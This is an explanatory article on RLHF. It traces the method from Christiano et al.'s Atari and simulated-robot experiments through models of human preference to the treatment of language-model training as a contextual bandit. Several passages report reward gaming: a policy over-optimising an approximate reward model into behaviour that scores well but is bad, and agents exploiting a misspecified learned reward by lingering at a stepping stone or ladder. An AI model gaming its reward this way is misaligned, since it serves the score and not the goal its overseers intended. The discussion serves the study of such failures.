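# From Long-Horizon Control to Sequence-Level Bandits in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

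## What kinds of reinforcement learning problem are being compared?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts on something outside itself (the environment), receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and learns to favour actions that score well. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces that rule with a model of human judgement. People pick which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and the network's output serves as the reward.

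*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, where a single run contains a long chain of small decisions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) dates the move to language models to 2019. A language model receives a prompt, writes a whole response and gets one score for it. The method is much the same in both cases, but the learning problem is quite different.

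### States, actions and returns

Lambert's first example is a thermostat. The *state* is the current room temperature, say 65°F. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In RLHF the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, written θ. An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, and a *trajectory* is the record of its states, actions and rewards.

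Switching the heater on at 65°F earns nothing at that moment. The payoff comes some steps later, when the room has warmed up. So the agent has to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead a reward still matters. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots, giving effective horizons of 100 and 200 steps. Their Atari agents took about 15 steps a second, so 100 steps is a little under seven seconds of play. The weights shrink gradually, so an Atari reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

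There are two separate reasons to discount rewards. The first is that the plain sum of rewards can be infinite if a task never ends, and a γ below 1 keeps it finite, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The second is to make the learning signal less noisy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) uses γ only for this purpose and treats the undiscounted total as the real goal. The drawback is that the algorithm ignores any effect that comes much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. Lambert notes that practitioners almost always set γ = 1 in language-model RLHF. The score there belongs to the whole response, so there is no good reason to count some of its tokens (words or pieces of words) less than others.

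The *horizon* is the number of decisions over which a learning algorithm must trace an action's consequences. It cannot exceed the length of the episode, and discounting can make it shorter.

### MDPs and bandits

The standard model of sequential choice is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution d₀ over starting states, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The thermostat meets this condition if temperature is all that matters. It fails if the heater takes a while to get hot and the state leaves out how long the heater has been running.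 The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state.

A *contextual bandit* is a much smaller problem. The agent sees a context, chooses one action and receives a reward, which ends the interaction. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) For example, a website might choose a headline for each visitor and record whether the visitor clicks. The headline shown to one visitor doesn't affect who visits next.

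To get a bandit from an MDP, let every action lead straight to the end of the episode. The context is then just the starting state. The general objective for a policy π,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

has only one term left when the episode length T is 1:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s, a)\right].$$

Both γ and P have dropped out, so a bandit is an MDP whose episode lasts one step. A bandit can still be hard, because the set of possible actions may be enormous, the reward may be noisy, and the agent only finds out the reward of the action it took. But there is no delay between an action and its reward. Treating a language model's whole response as a single action gives a bandit, while treating each token as an action gives an MDP with the same score at the end.

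### Credit assignment

When reward is delayed, a learning algorithm has to work out which actions in an episode were responsible for it. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a small game. The agent chooses between two actions in every state, and gets a reward of 1 if it finishes on the winning square and 0 otherwise. Only the first action affects where it finishes.

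Suppose the game lasts ten moves, only the first move decides the outcome, and the policy chooses each move by tossing a fair coin. It wins half of all episodes. The record of a winning episode doesn't show which of the ten moves mattered, so an algorithm that strengthens whatever preceded a win will strengthen all ten, including the nine that had no effect. These mistakes cancel out because the irrelevant moves are just as common in losing games, but this takes many episodes.

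Three quantities make this precise. The *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

At the start of the coin-tossing game, V is 1/2. The winning first move has Q = 1, so its advantage is +1/2, and the losing move's advantage is −1/2. The first move settles the result, so V is then 1 or 0 and every later move has an advantage of zero. Having the true advantages would solve credit assignment in this game. In practice the algorithm has to estimate them, often with a second network, the *critic*, that learns to predict V.

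Pignatelli and colleagues use the game to separate credit from optimality. Any move after the first is "optimal", in that a perfect player could make it, yet it contributes nothing to the win. A policy can therefore play perfectly even if nobody has worked out which of its moves mattered. In a bandit, there is no need to work out which action earned the reward, because only one was taken. The question still matters elsewhere in language-model training. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) treats credit assignment as the shared bottleneck in training models to reason and to act as agents.

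### The policy gradient, and why it is noisy

Most of the algorithms in RLHF improve the policy with some version of one formula, the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \times A(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely. The advantage determines the size and sign of the change, so actions that do better than the policy's average become more likely and worse ones become less likely. Lambert derives the formula by differentiating the log-probability of a whole trajectory. The transition function P drops out because it doesn't depend on θ, so the agent can learn without a model of the environment.

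REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, replaces the advantage in the formula with the observed return minus a *baseline*, such as an average of recent rewards. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged and can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimates. PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF for language models, adds a critic and limits the size of each update.

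The formula is exact, but nobody can compute the expectation in it, so the algorithm estimates it by averaging over a limited number of episodes. The estimate is noisy. Schulman and colleagues point out that the variance of this estimate grows with the horizon, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later actions.

Longer episodes can make the effect of a single action much harder to detect. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 or 0, decided by a fair coin flip, and one particular action raises the expected return by 0.1. The standard deviation of the return is about 0.5 in a one-step episode and about 5 in a 100-step episode, so detecting the same 0.1 with the same confidence takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes. Some of this variation comes from the policy, which samples its actions at random. The rest comes from randomness in how the environment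 responds to an action, which is absent in a deterministic environment.

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) came close to isolating the effect of horizon length. Their agent labels handwritten digits, one per step, and gets a reward of 1 for each correct label. The digits arrive at random, so no label affects what happens later, and the correct horizon is a single step. They then raised γ to lengthen the algorithm's horizon from 1 step to 256, which made it credit each action with later rewards as well. At a horizon of 1, their formula gives γ = 0, and the algorithm correctly treats the task as a contextual bandit. Longer horizons only add noise to the advantage estimates.

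The best model size for a given amount of training compute follows a power law in compute. In the experiment, lengthening the horizon mostly changed the law's coefficient, not its exponent. A separate exponent, for how performance grows with experience, seemed to drop as the horizon grew, but the researchers attributed this to a measurement problem caused by under-training. So at least in this toy task, an unnecessarily long horizon increases the amount of training needed. The experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to learn when early actions have late effects, because the task was designed so that none do.

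### Rewards from comparisons

All of this assumes a reward, which can be hard to specify. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Anyone can recognise a scrambled egg, but it is hard to define that goal as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Having a person score every step is also impractical, since the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, and a network called the *reward model* learns from their judgements to score the rest.

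The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people compare two clips more consistently than they score one. They also tested whether the network learns better from comparisons than from scores. On the simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The scores in both cases came from the task's true reward rather than from people, so the results are evidence about what a network can learn easily, but not about human consistency.

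To turn comparisons into rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If the reward model gives two pieces of behaviour total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a person will prefer either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

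Only the difference R₁ − R₂ enters the formula, so comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward. This doesn't matter in a bandit, because adding a constant to every action's reward doesn't change which action is best. It can matter in a longer task. If the agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus per step encourages it to keep going and a constant penalty encourages it to stop, but both cancel in R₁ − R₂ when the clips being compared are of equal length.

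### KL divergence

A reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that pursues it too hard can drift into behaviour that scores well and is bad. Language-model RLHF therefore keeps the policy close to the model it started from, the *reference model*. The standard measure of how far the policy has moved is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between two sets of probabilities P and Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

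Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model (Q) gives each a probability of 50 per cent, and after some training the policy (P) gives yes 90 per cent and no 10. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the policy still matched the reference model. Swapping P and Q gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence rises steeply when the policy gives a high probability to an answer that the reference model gives a low one. If the reference model had given yes only 1 per cent, the divergence for the same policy would be about 3.8.

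Training then maximises the reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the designer picks. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The table below compares the two problems. The middle column describes the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, and the right-hand column describes the usual setup for language models, based on accounts by Lambert and by Kaufmann and colleagues.

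| | Games and simulated robots (2017) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an action | One game move or one set of joint forces | A whole response, or one token in the token-level view |
| Episode length | Many steps | One step, or one step per token |
| Where reward arrives | At every step, from the reward model | Once, for the complete response |
| What people compare | Two clips of one to two seconds, usually from different starting points | Two or more responses to the same prompt |
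| How the policy starts | Random weights | A pretrained language model |
| Is the environment random? | It can be: Atari episodes open with 0 to 30 idle steps | No, apart from the draw of the prompt: each new token is simply added to the text |

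## How did agents learn Atari games and simulated robotics from clip comparisons?

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and on eight movement tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The movement tasks included making a one-legged robot hop forward and keeping a pendulum upright. All fifteen tasks have a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure progress and to simulate a perfectly consistent labeller. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model couldn't read it. In the main runs, the agent learned the goal only from a person's choices between pairs of clips.

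### Three processes at once

Training consists of three processes that run side by side, without waiting for each other:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips out of this behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip or clicks "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far.

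A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards every "can't tell".

An Atari run opens with 500 comparisons between clips of an untrained policy. The reward model makes 200 passes over them before the policy starts to learn, because a policy that chases an untrained reward model might pick up a bad habit it can't lose. New questions then arrive at a falling rate, which halves by about five million frames. The reward model keeps only the latest 3,000 answers, so it stays in step with the situations the policy now reaches. (Agents did much worse when all the answers came from the start of training.)

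Since the reward model keeps changing, the same move can earn a different reward an hour later. The researchers chose policy-gradient algorithms because they work well even when rewards change. For Atari they used *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), which trains a policy and a critic together. For the robots they used *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy.

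### From one verdict to 25 rewards

An Atari clip lasts 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The reward model predicts a reward for every step and adds these up without discounting, so an event counts the same wherever it occurs in the clip. The sums for the two clips being compared then go into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 1.2 for the first clip and 0.4 for the second. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. The adjustment is small here but matters a lot when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, the plain formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that a person prefers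 the lower-scoring clip, so a single mistaken label would have a large effect on the reward model. With the 10 per cent allowance, that chance never falls below 5 per cent.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the answers, and the software rescales their outputs and averages them. To choose questions, the software draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and shows people the ones on which the three networks disagree most. On some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) went back to random picking in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

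At first, a single comparison pushes the rewards of all 25 steps in a clip equally. Training raises the log of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. If P is that probability, the derivative of its log with respect to the reward of any one step is 1 − P in the preferred clip and −(1 − P) in the other. In the example, leaving out the random answers, the derivative is +0.31 for every step of the preferred clip and −0.31 for every step of the other, whether the step shows the ball smashing a brick or the paddle sitting still.

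The differences arise because one network scores every step of every clip. Frames with an idle paddle appear about equally often in winning and losing clips, so the upward and downward pushes on their scores cancel, while frames with a breaking brick appear mostly in winning clips, so their scores rise. The same averaging identifies the one decisive move in the coin-tossing game, but here it has to separate only 25 steps instead of a whole episode.

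Averaging doesn't always reveal how much reward each step deserves. Take a clip of three steps with a sum of 1.2. The rewards could be 0.4 each, or 0, 0 and 1.2, or 2, −1 and 0.2, and the formula gives the same prediction for all of them. Only other clips, in which the same kinds of step appear in different combinations, can distinguish these possibilities. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this ambiguity harms training, because the network learns to rank whole clips but the reinforcement learning algorithm uses it to score single steps. Their method instead learns a score for whole segments and trains the policy to imitate every action in a segment, with a weight that grows exponentially with the segment's score. It beat existing methods on simulated robots, though the preferences came from a program with access to expert measures such as the true reward, not from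 a person.

### Who traces which consequences

Christiano and colleagues split the credit assignment problem between people, the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and their instructions to labellers make the split explicit. Labellers first played each Atari game for five minutes. The researchers then told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in it, not how the agent had got into its situation. Labellers were therefore not to favour a clip because it came from a later level or the agent had more lives left. They were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, and as definitely bad if it showed the agent dying.

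In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Under these instructions, a clip in which the submarine shoots two fish while its air runs low is good, and a clip from a few seconds later in which it suffocates is bad. Neither the labeller nor the reward model has to connect the two. The reward model only needs to give a low reward to the frames of suffocation, and A2C has to learn to surface in time.

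On Atari, A2C's effective horizon of about 100 steps was four times the length of a clip. The algorithm adds up the predicted rewards over five steps and relies on the critic's estimate for everything after that. For the robots, the horizon of about 200 steps was between three and thirteen clips long. Each human judgment therefore covered a small part of the time over which actions had consequences. Learning the longer-term effects of actions was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, about as hard as it would have been with a reward written by a programmer.

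The split also saved people time on each comparison. In earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, people compared whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as many hours of human work.

### Why the researchers removed episode endings

Many of these tasks normally end when something goes wrong, such as a robot falling over. These endings reveal part of the goal even if the agent never sees the true reward. For example, if the predicted rewards happen to be positive, an agent will learn to stay on its feet because falling stops the rewards, even if no labeller has objected to a fall. The researchers wanted human feedback to be the only source of information about the goal, so they made the episodes continue. In the robot tasks, they replaced the ending with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had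 to learn about from comparisons. Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the algorithm received no signal when this happened and treated the whole run as one continuous game.

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, and removing the endings also avoids the problem this can cause. The researchers set the zero point arbitrarily by shifting the average reward to zero, which is harmless as long as the episode can't end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a maze where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the exit. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step instead, and its best plan is to avoid the exit forever. In their own maze-like tasks, the summed-reward method failed badly until they added a workaround, and they suspect this problem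 is partly why fixed-length episodes became common practice.

### What the agents learned

On the robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward, although the results varied more from run to run. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as the same number of answers from the simulated labeller, which always preferred the clip with more true reward. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while each simulated result is an average of five. One of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight tasks.

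With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to follow, because the reward model gave positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. If so, spreading credit this way helped the agents, since an agent that gets some reward for leaning forward before it takes a step has less to work out for itself. This kind of help is usually called *reward shaping*.

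Atari was harder. With 5,500 human answers, the agents learned something on most of the games, usually about as much as with the same number of simulated answers or slightly less. The simulated labeller gives a clearer picture of what the method itself could do:

| Game | Result with simulated answers, compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, with only 3,300 answers |
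| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Clear improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Poor; training on the true reward also struggled |

People did better than the simulated labeller on two tasks, one in simulated robotics and one in Atari. For the Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions told labellers to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. The built-in reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent earns reward by overtaking other cars, which random driving hardly ever does, so the agent has little reward to learn from at first. The human labellers favoured clips in which the agent was getting closer to a car ahead, and the resulting agent outscored one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own reward.

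In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. The agent never got past the first level with human answers, but the same algorithm did fairly well with simulated ones, so the problem was probably in the labelling. The researchers suspect that clips of under two seconds are confusing to watch in this game.

The researchers also used comparisons to teach behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars, although changes of scenery confused it. The researchers gave all the feedback for these three tasks themselves and judged success by watching, because they had no reward to measure it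 against.

This took very little human input. The 5,500 Atari comparisons covered at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps of play, or about 0.5 per cent. Making them took roughly five hours, which the researchers estimated would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

### How long should a clip be?

Comparing single frames instead of clips would have removed the ambiguity about which step deserves the credit. The researchers tried this on the robot tasks, but it did much worse for the same number of comparisons. They couldn't try it on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames. In general, longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame.

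The best clip length therefore depends on what is scarce, and here that was the labeller's time. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the point where that proportional growth begins, so they used clips of one to two seconds. Labellers answered the average question in three to five seconds. So the clip length reflects how quickly people can make sense of a video, not how long an action's consequences last in the game, and the two may have been badly matched in Qbert.

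### Do people really add up rewards?

The summed-reward formula contains a claim about people, namely that they judge a clip only by the good and bad things that happen in it. Knox and colleagues dispute this in their 2022 paper. They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

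V* and Q* are the values from the previous section, but for the best possible policy and not the current one. The probability of preferring a clip follows the Bradley–Terry formula as before, with minus the regret in place of the summed reward. If nothing in the environment is random, the terms in the middle cancel, and what remains is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

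In the earlier maze, where each step has a reward of −1, an agent ten steps from the exit has a V* of −10. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the exit, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret of the good clip is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and that of the bad clip is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the good clip 98 per cent of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

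Another of their examples compares a clip of a car speeding towards a wall, which ends just before the crash, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so the summed-reward model predicts a preference for the first.

The two models also treat luck differently. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is more than 10. A labeller who always picks the clip with the higher sum will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so even unlimited answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. A labeller who goes by regret will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe one to both if it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited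 answers from a regret-based labeller always determine the best policies. However, their counterexample with the gamble only works if the labeller never makes mistakes. If people err more often on close calls, as Bradley–Terry assumes, their error rates give information about the size of the rewards. The problem with the zero point remains with or without such errors.

The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them a game of driving a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and there were small penalties and bonuses along the way. Fifty people gave 1,812 preferences. When the difference in summed reward between two clips was held fixed, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. The average prediction error (the negative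 log of the probability given to the person's actual choice) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for coin tossing. So the regret model typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and the summed-reward model about 54 per cent. The gap is fairly small, and neither model predicts people very well. But with roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with about 180 or more, both models always did.

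### The case for adding up anyway

The regret model is much harder to use. V* depends on the reward, so the algorithm has to solve the task again for every reward function it considers during training. Knox and colleagues used an approximation to do this on small grids. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) avoids repeatedly solving the task by replacing the advantage in the regret model with the log-probability that the policy gives to each action. It then trains the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

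The regret model also requires more of the labeller, who has to recognise the best move. This is plausible for a van on a grid, but less so for someone who has played Seaquest for five minutes, or for any task where people want the machine to do better than they can.

The summed-reward method may work even if its assumption is false. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study what happens when people judge clips by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards. The network then learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, Q* − V*, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. An agent that treats this as a reward still ends up with the right policy. It also learns faster, because the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward and the agent doesn't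 need to look ahead. The labellers have already done the long-range credit assignment that the reinforcement learning algorithm was supposed to do.

This result holds exactly only if the network learns the advantage without error. With small errors, a loop of moves can have a positive total advantage, and the agent will then repeat it forever. In 1,080 test runs on small grids, treating the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted whether performance improved or worsened in 73 of those.

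Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object to both models and propose one in between. In their model, people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards plus the future reward they *expect* from its last state, even if that expectation is wrong. For example, a person watching a robot look for treasure on a grid might wrongly believe that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure. This person will prefer a clip in which the robot heads left. The regret model assumes that the person knows how the grid works, so under that model the preference implies that something valuable is on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's model can explain the preference by a mistaken belief instead. They support their model with a theorem and computer experiments.

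They also cite the finding by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards anticipate later ones, as a sign that people take the future into account. This isn't good evidence, because the finding comes from the runs with 1,400 simulated answers, where the simulated labeller used only the true reward inside each clip. Any anticipation must have come from how the network distributed credit. The Enduro result is better evidence, because people there favoured cars that had not yet overtaken anyone, despite being told to judge by what happens in the clip.

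If people do judge by expected future reward, the summed-reward method can go badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with three states. The agent waits a long time in a starting state, passes through a stepping stone where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal with a large reward before returning to the start. If the wait averages 100 steps and the goal's reward is 20, a full cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the reward model gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 because people were pleased to see the agent get there. Staying there then yields a predicted reward of 1 per step, against about 0.21 for completing the cycle, so the agent stays and loses a true point at every step. An agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge did something similar when it stayed at the top of a ladder on the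 way to a key.

The two analyses reach very different conclusions because one assumes that people's answers reflect the advantage, and the other assumes that they reflect expected future reward. Standing still on the stepping stone has a negative advantage because it is a bad choice, but its expected future reward stays high however long the agent has been there, because the stepping stone is a good position.

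### Later tests on people

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, went back to the delivery game and tried to change how people judge. Without training, people again leaned towards regret. Training moved them significantly towards whichever model the researchers had taught. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, while asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. Each of these groups had only nine or ten people.

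So the model people follow may not be fixed. Christiano and colleagues told their labellers, in effect, to use the summed-reward model, and their answers may well have fitted it better than those of the people who judged the delivery game. But getting people to follow the model isn't enough to make it work. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to add up rewards, their answers fitted the summed-reward model better, yet the reward functions learned from them led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the model's inability to determine the reward. *SP3O* (2026) uses an alternative preference model, between summed reward and regret, which includes a version of the Q function so that a clip's final state and action affect the predicted preference.

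The dispute matters because the two clips in a comparison start from different states and stop before the consequences have played out, so a labeller has to decide how to account for the different starts and the unseen consequences. Knox and colleagues note that the summed-reward and regret models make identical predictions if two segments start from the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness in the environment. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions, as long as the conversation ends after the response.

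## Why does one score per response make the problem a bandit?

RLHF for language models compares responses of this kind, and each training episode ends once the policy has finished one response and received its score. The network chooses each token separately, but because the score is for the whole response, we can treat the response as one action, which makes the task a contextual bandit. This is exactly true under a few conditions, which hold when a model summarises a Reddit post but not when it talks with someone.

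### From translation to instructions

Machine translation researchers used this framing before RLHF was applied to language models. Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a translation system on one number per sentence. The system received a score for each translation it proposed, but not the correct translation or the scores other attempts would have received. "Structured" in the title means that the output is a whole sentence rather than a label from a short list.

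The feedback was simulated by a program that compared each translation with a hidden human one and computed BLEU, a measure of how much the wording overlaps. A system built from European Parliament proceedings learned from these scores how to rank its own candidate translations of news commentary. Its BLEU score rose from 0.258 to 0.271, while a system built from news translations reached 0.285.

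Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, extended the method to neural networks. They describe the earlier version as reinforcement learning in a single-state MDP. Their training loop takes an input, samples an output, gets a score and updates the weights. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, finds no marked algorithmic difference between this loop and RLHF for large language models. RLHF mainly adds a reward model that is trained on people's choices and supplies the score.

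Three papers from OpenAI, all co-written by Paul Christiano, brought that reward model to text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million parameters. In one group of tasks, the model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more, and people chose the continuation that was happiest or most vividly descriptive. In the other, it summarised a news article or Reddit post in up to 75 tokens. People chose the best of four responses each time, because reading the prompt takes effort and more options make better use of it. The model of their choices extends Bradley–Terry to four options:

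$$P(\text{option } b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x, y_i)}},$$

where x is the prompt, the y's are the responses and r is the reward model's score. With 5,000 such choices, about as many as the Atari agents needed, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for descriptiveness.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and returned to comparing summaries two at a time. They explain in a footnote that the reward model scores only entire summaries, an episode ends when the policy produces the end-of-text token, and the discount factor γ is 1.

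Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to almost any request. They trained their InstructGPT models on prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, who wanted stories, ideas, answers and rewritten text. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. They describe the training setup as a "bandit environment" that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode.

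There are two bandit problems here. The first is learning from human feedback, which the bandit literature calls a *dueling bandit* because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, people compare actions instead of giving them numerical scores. Once the reward model has learned from these comparisons, training the policy is an ordinary contextual bandit problem with a numerical reward.

### The reduction

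*From r to Q* (2024) sets out the token-level view. The state is the prompt x plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added at the end. Call the finished response y, with tokens y₁ to y_T. In any MDP, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and transitions:

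$$P(\text{trajectory}) = d_0(s_0) \times \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \times \prod_{t} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

For text, every transition probability is 1, because adding a given token to a given text can only produce one result. What remains is the probability of drawing the prompt and the policy's probability for each token:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = D(x) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = D(x)\, \pi(y \mid x).$$

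Here D is the distribution of prompts, and π(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing the whole response. The return is just as simple. All rewards before the last token are zero, and nothing is discounted, so the return is r(x, y). The objective is therefore

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right],$$

which is the bandit objective from the first section, with the prompt as the context and the response as the action.

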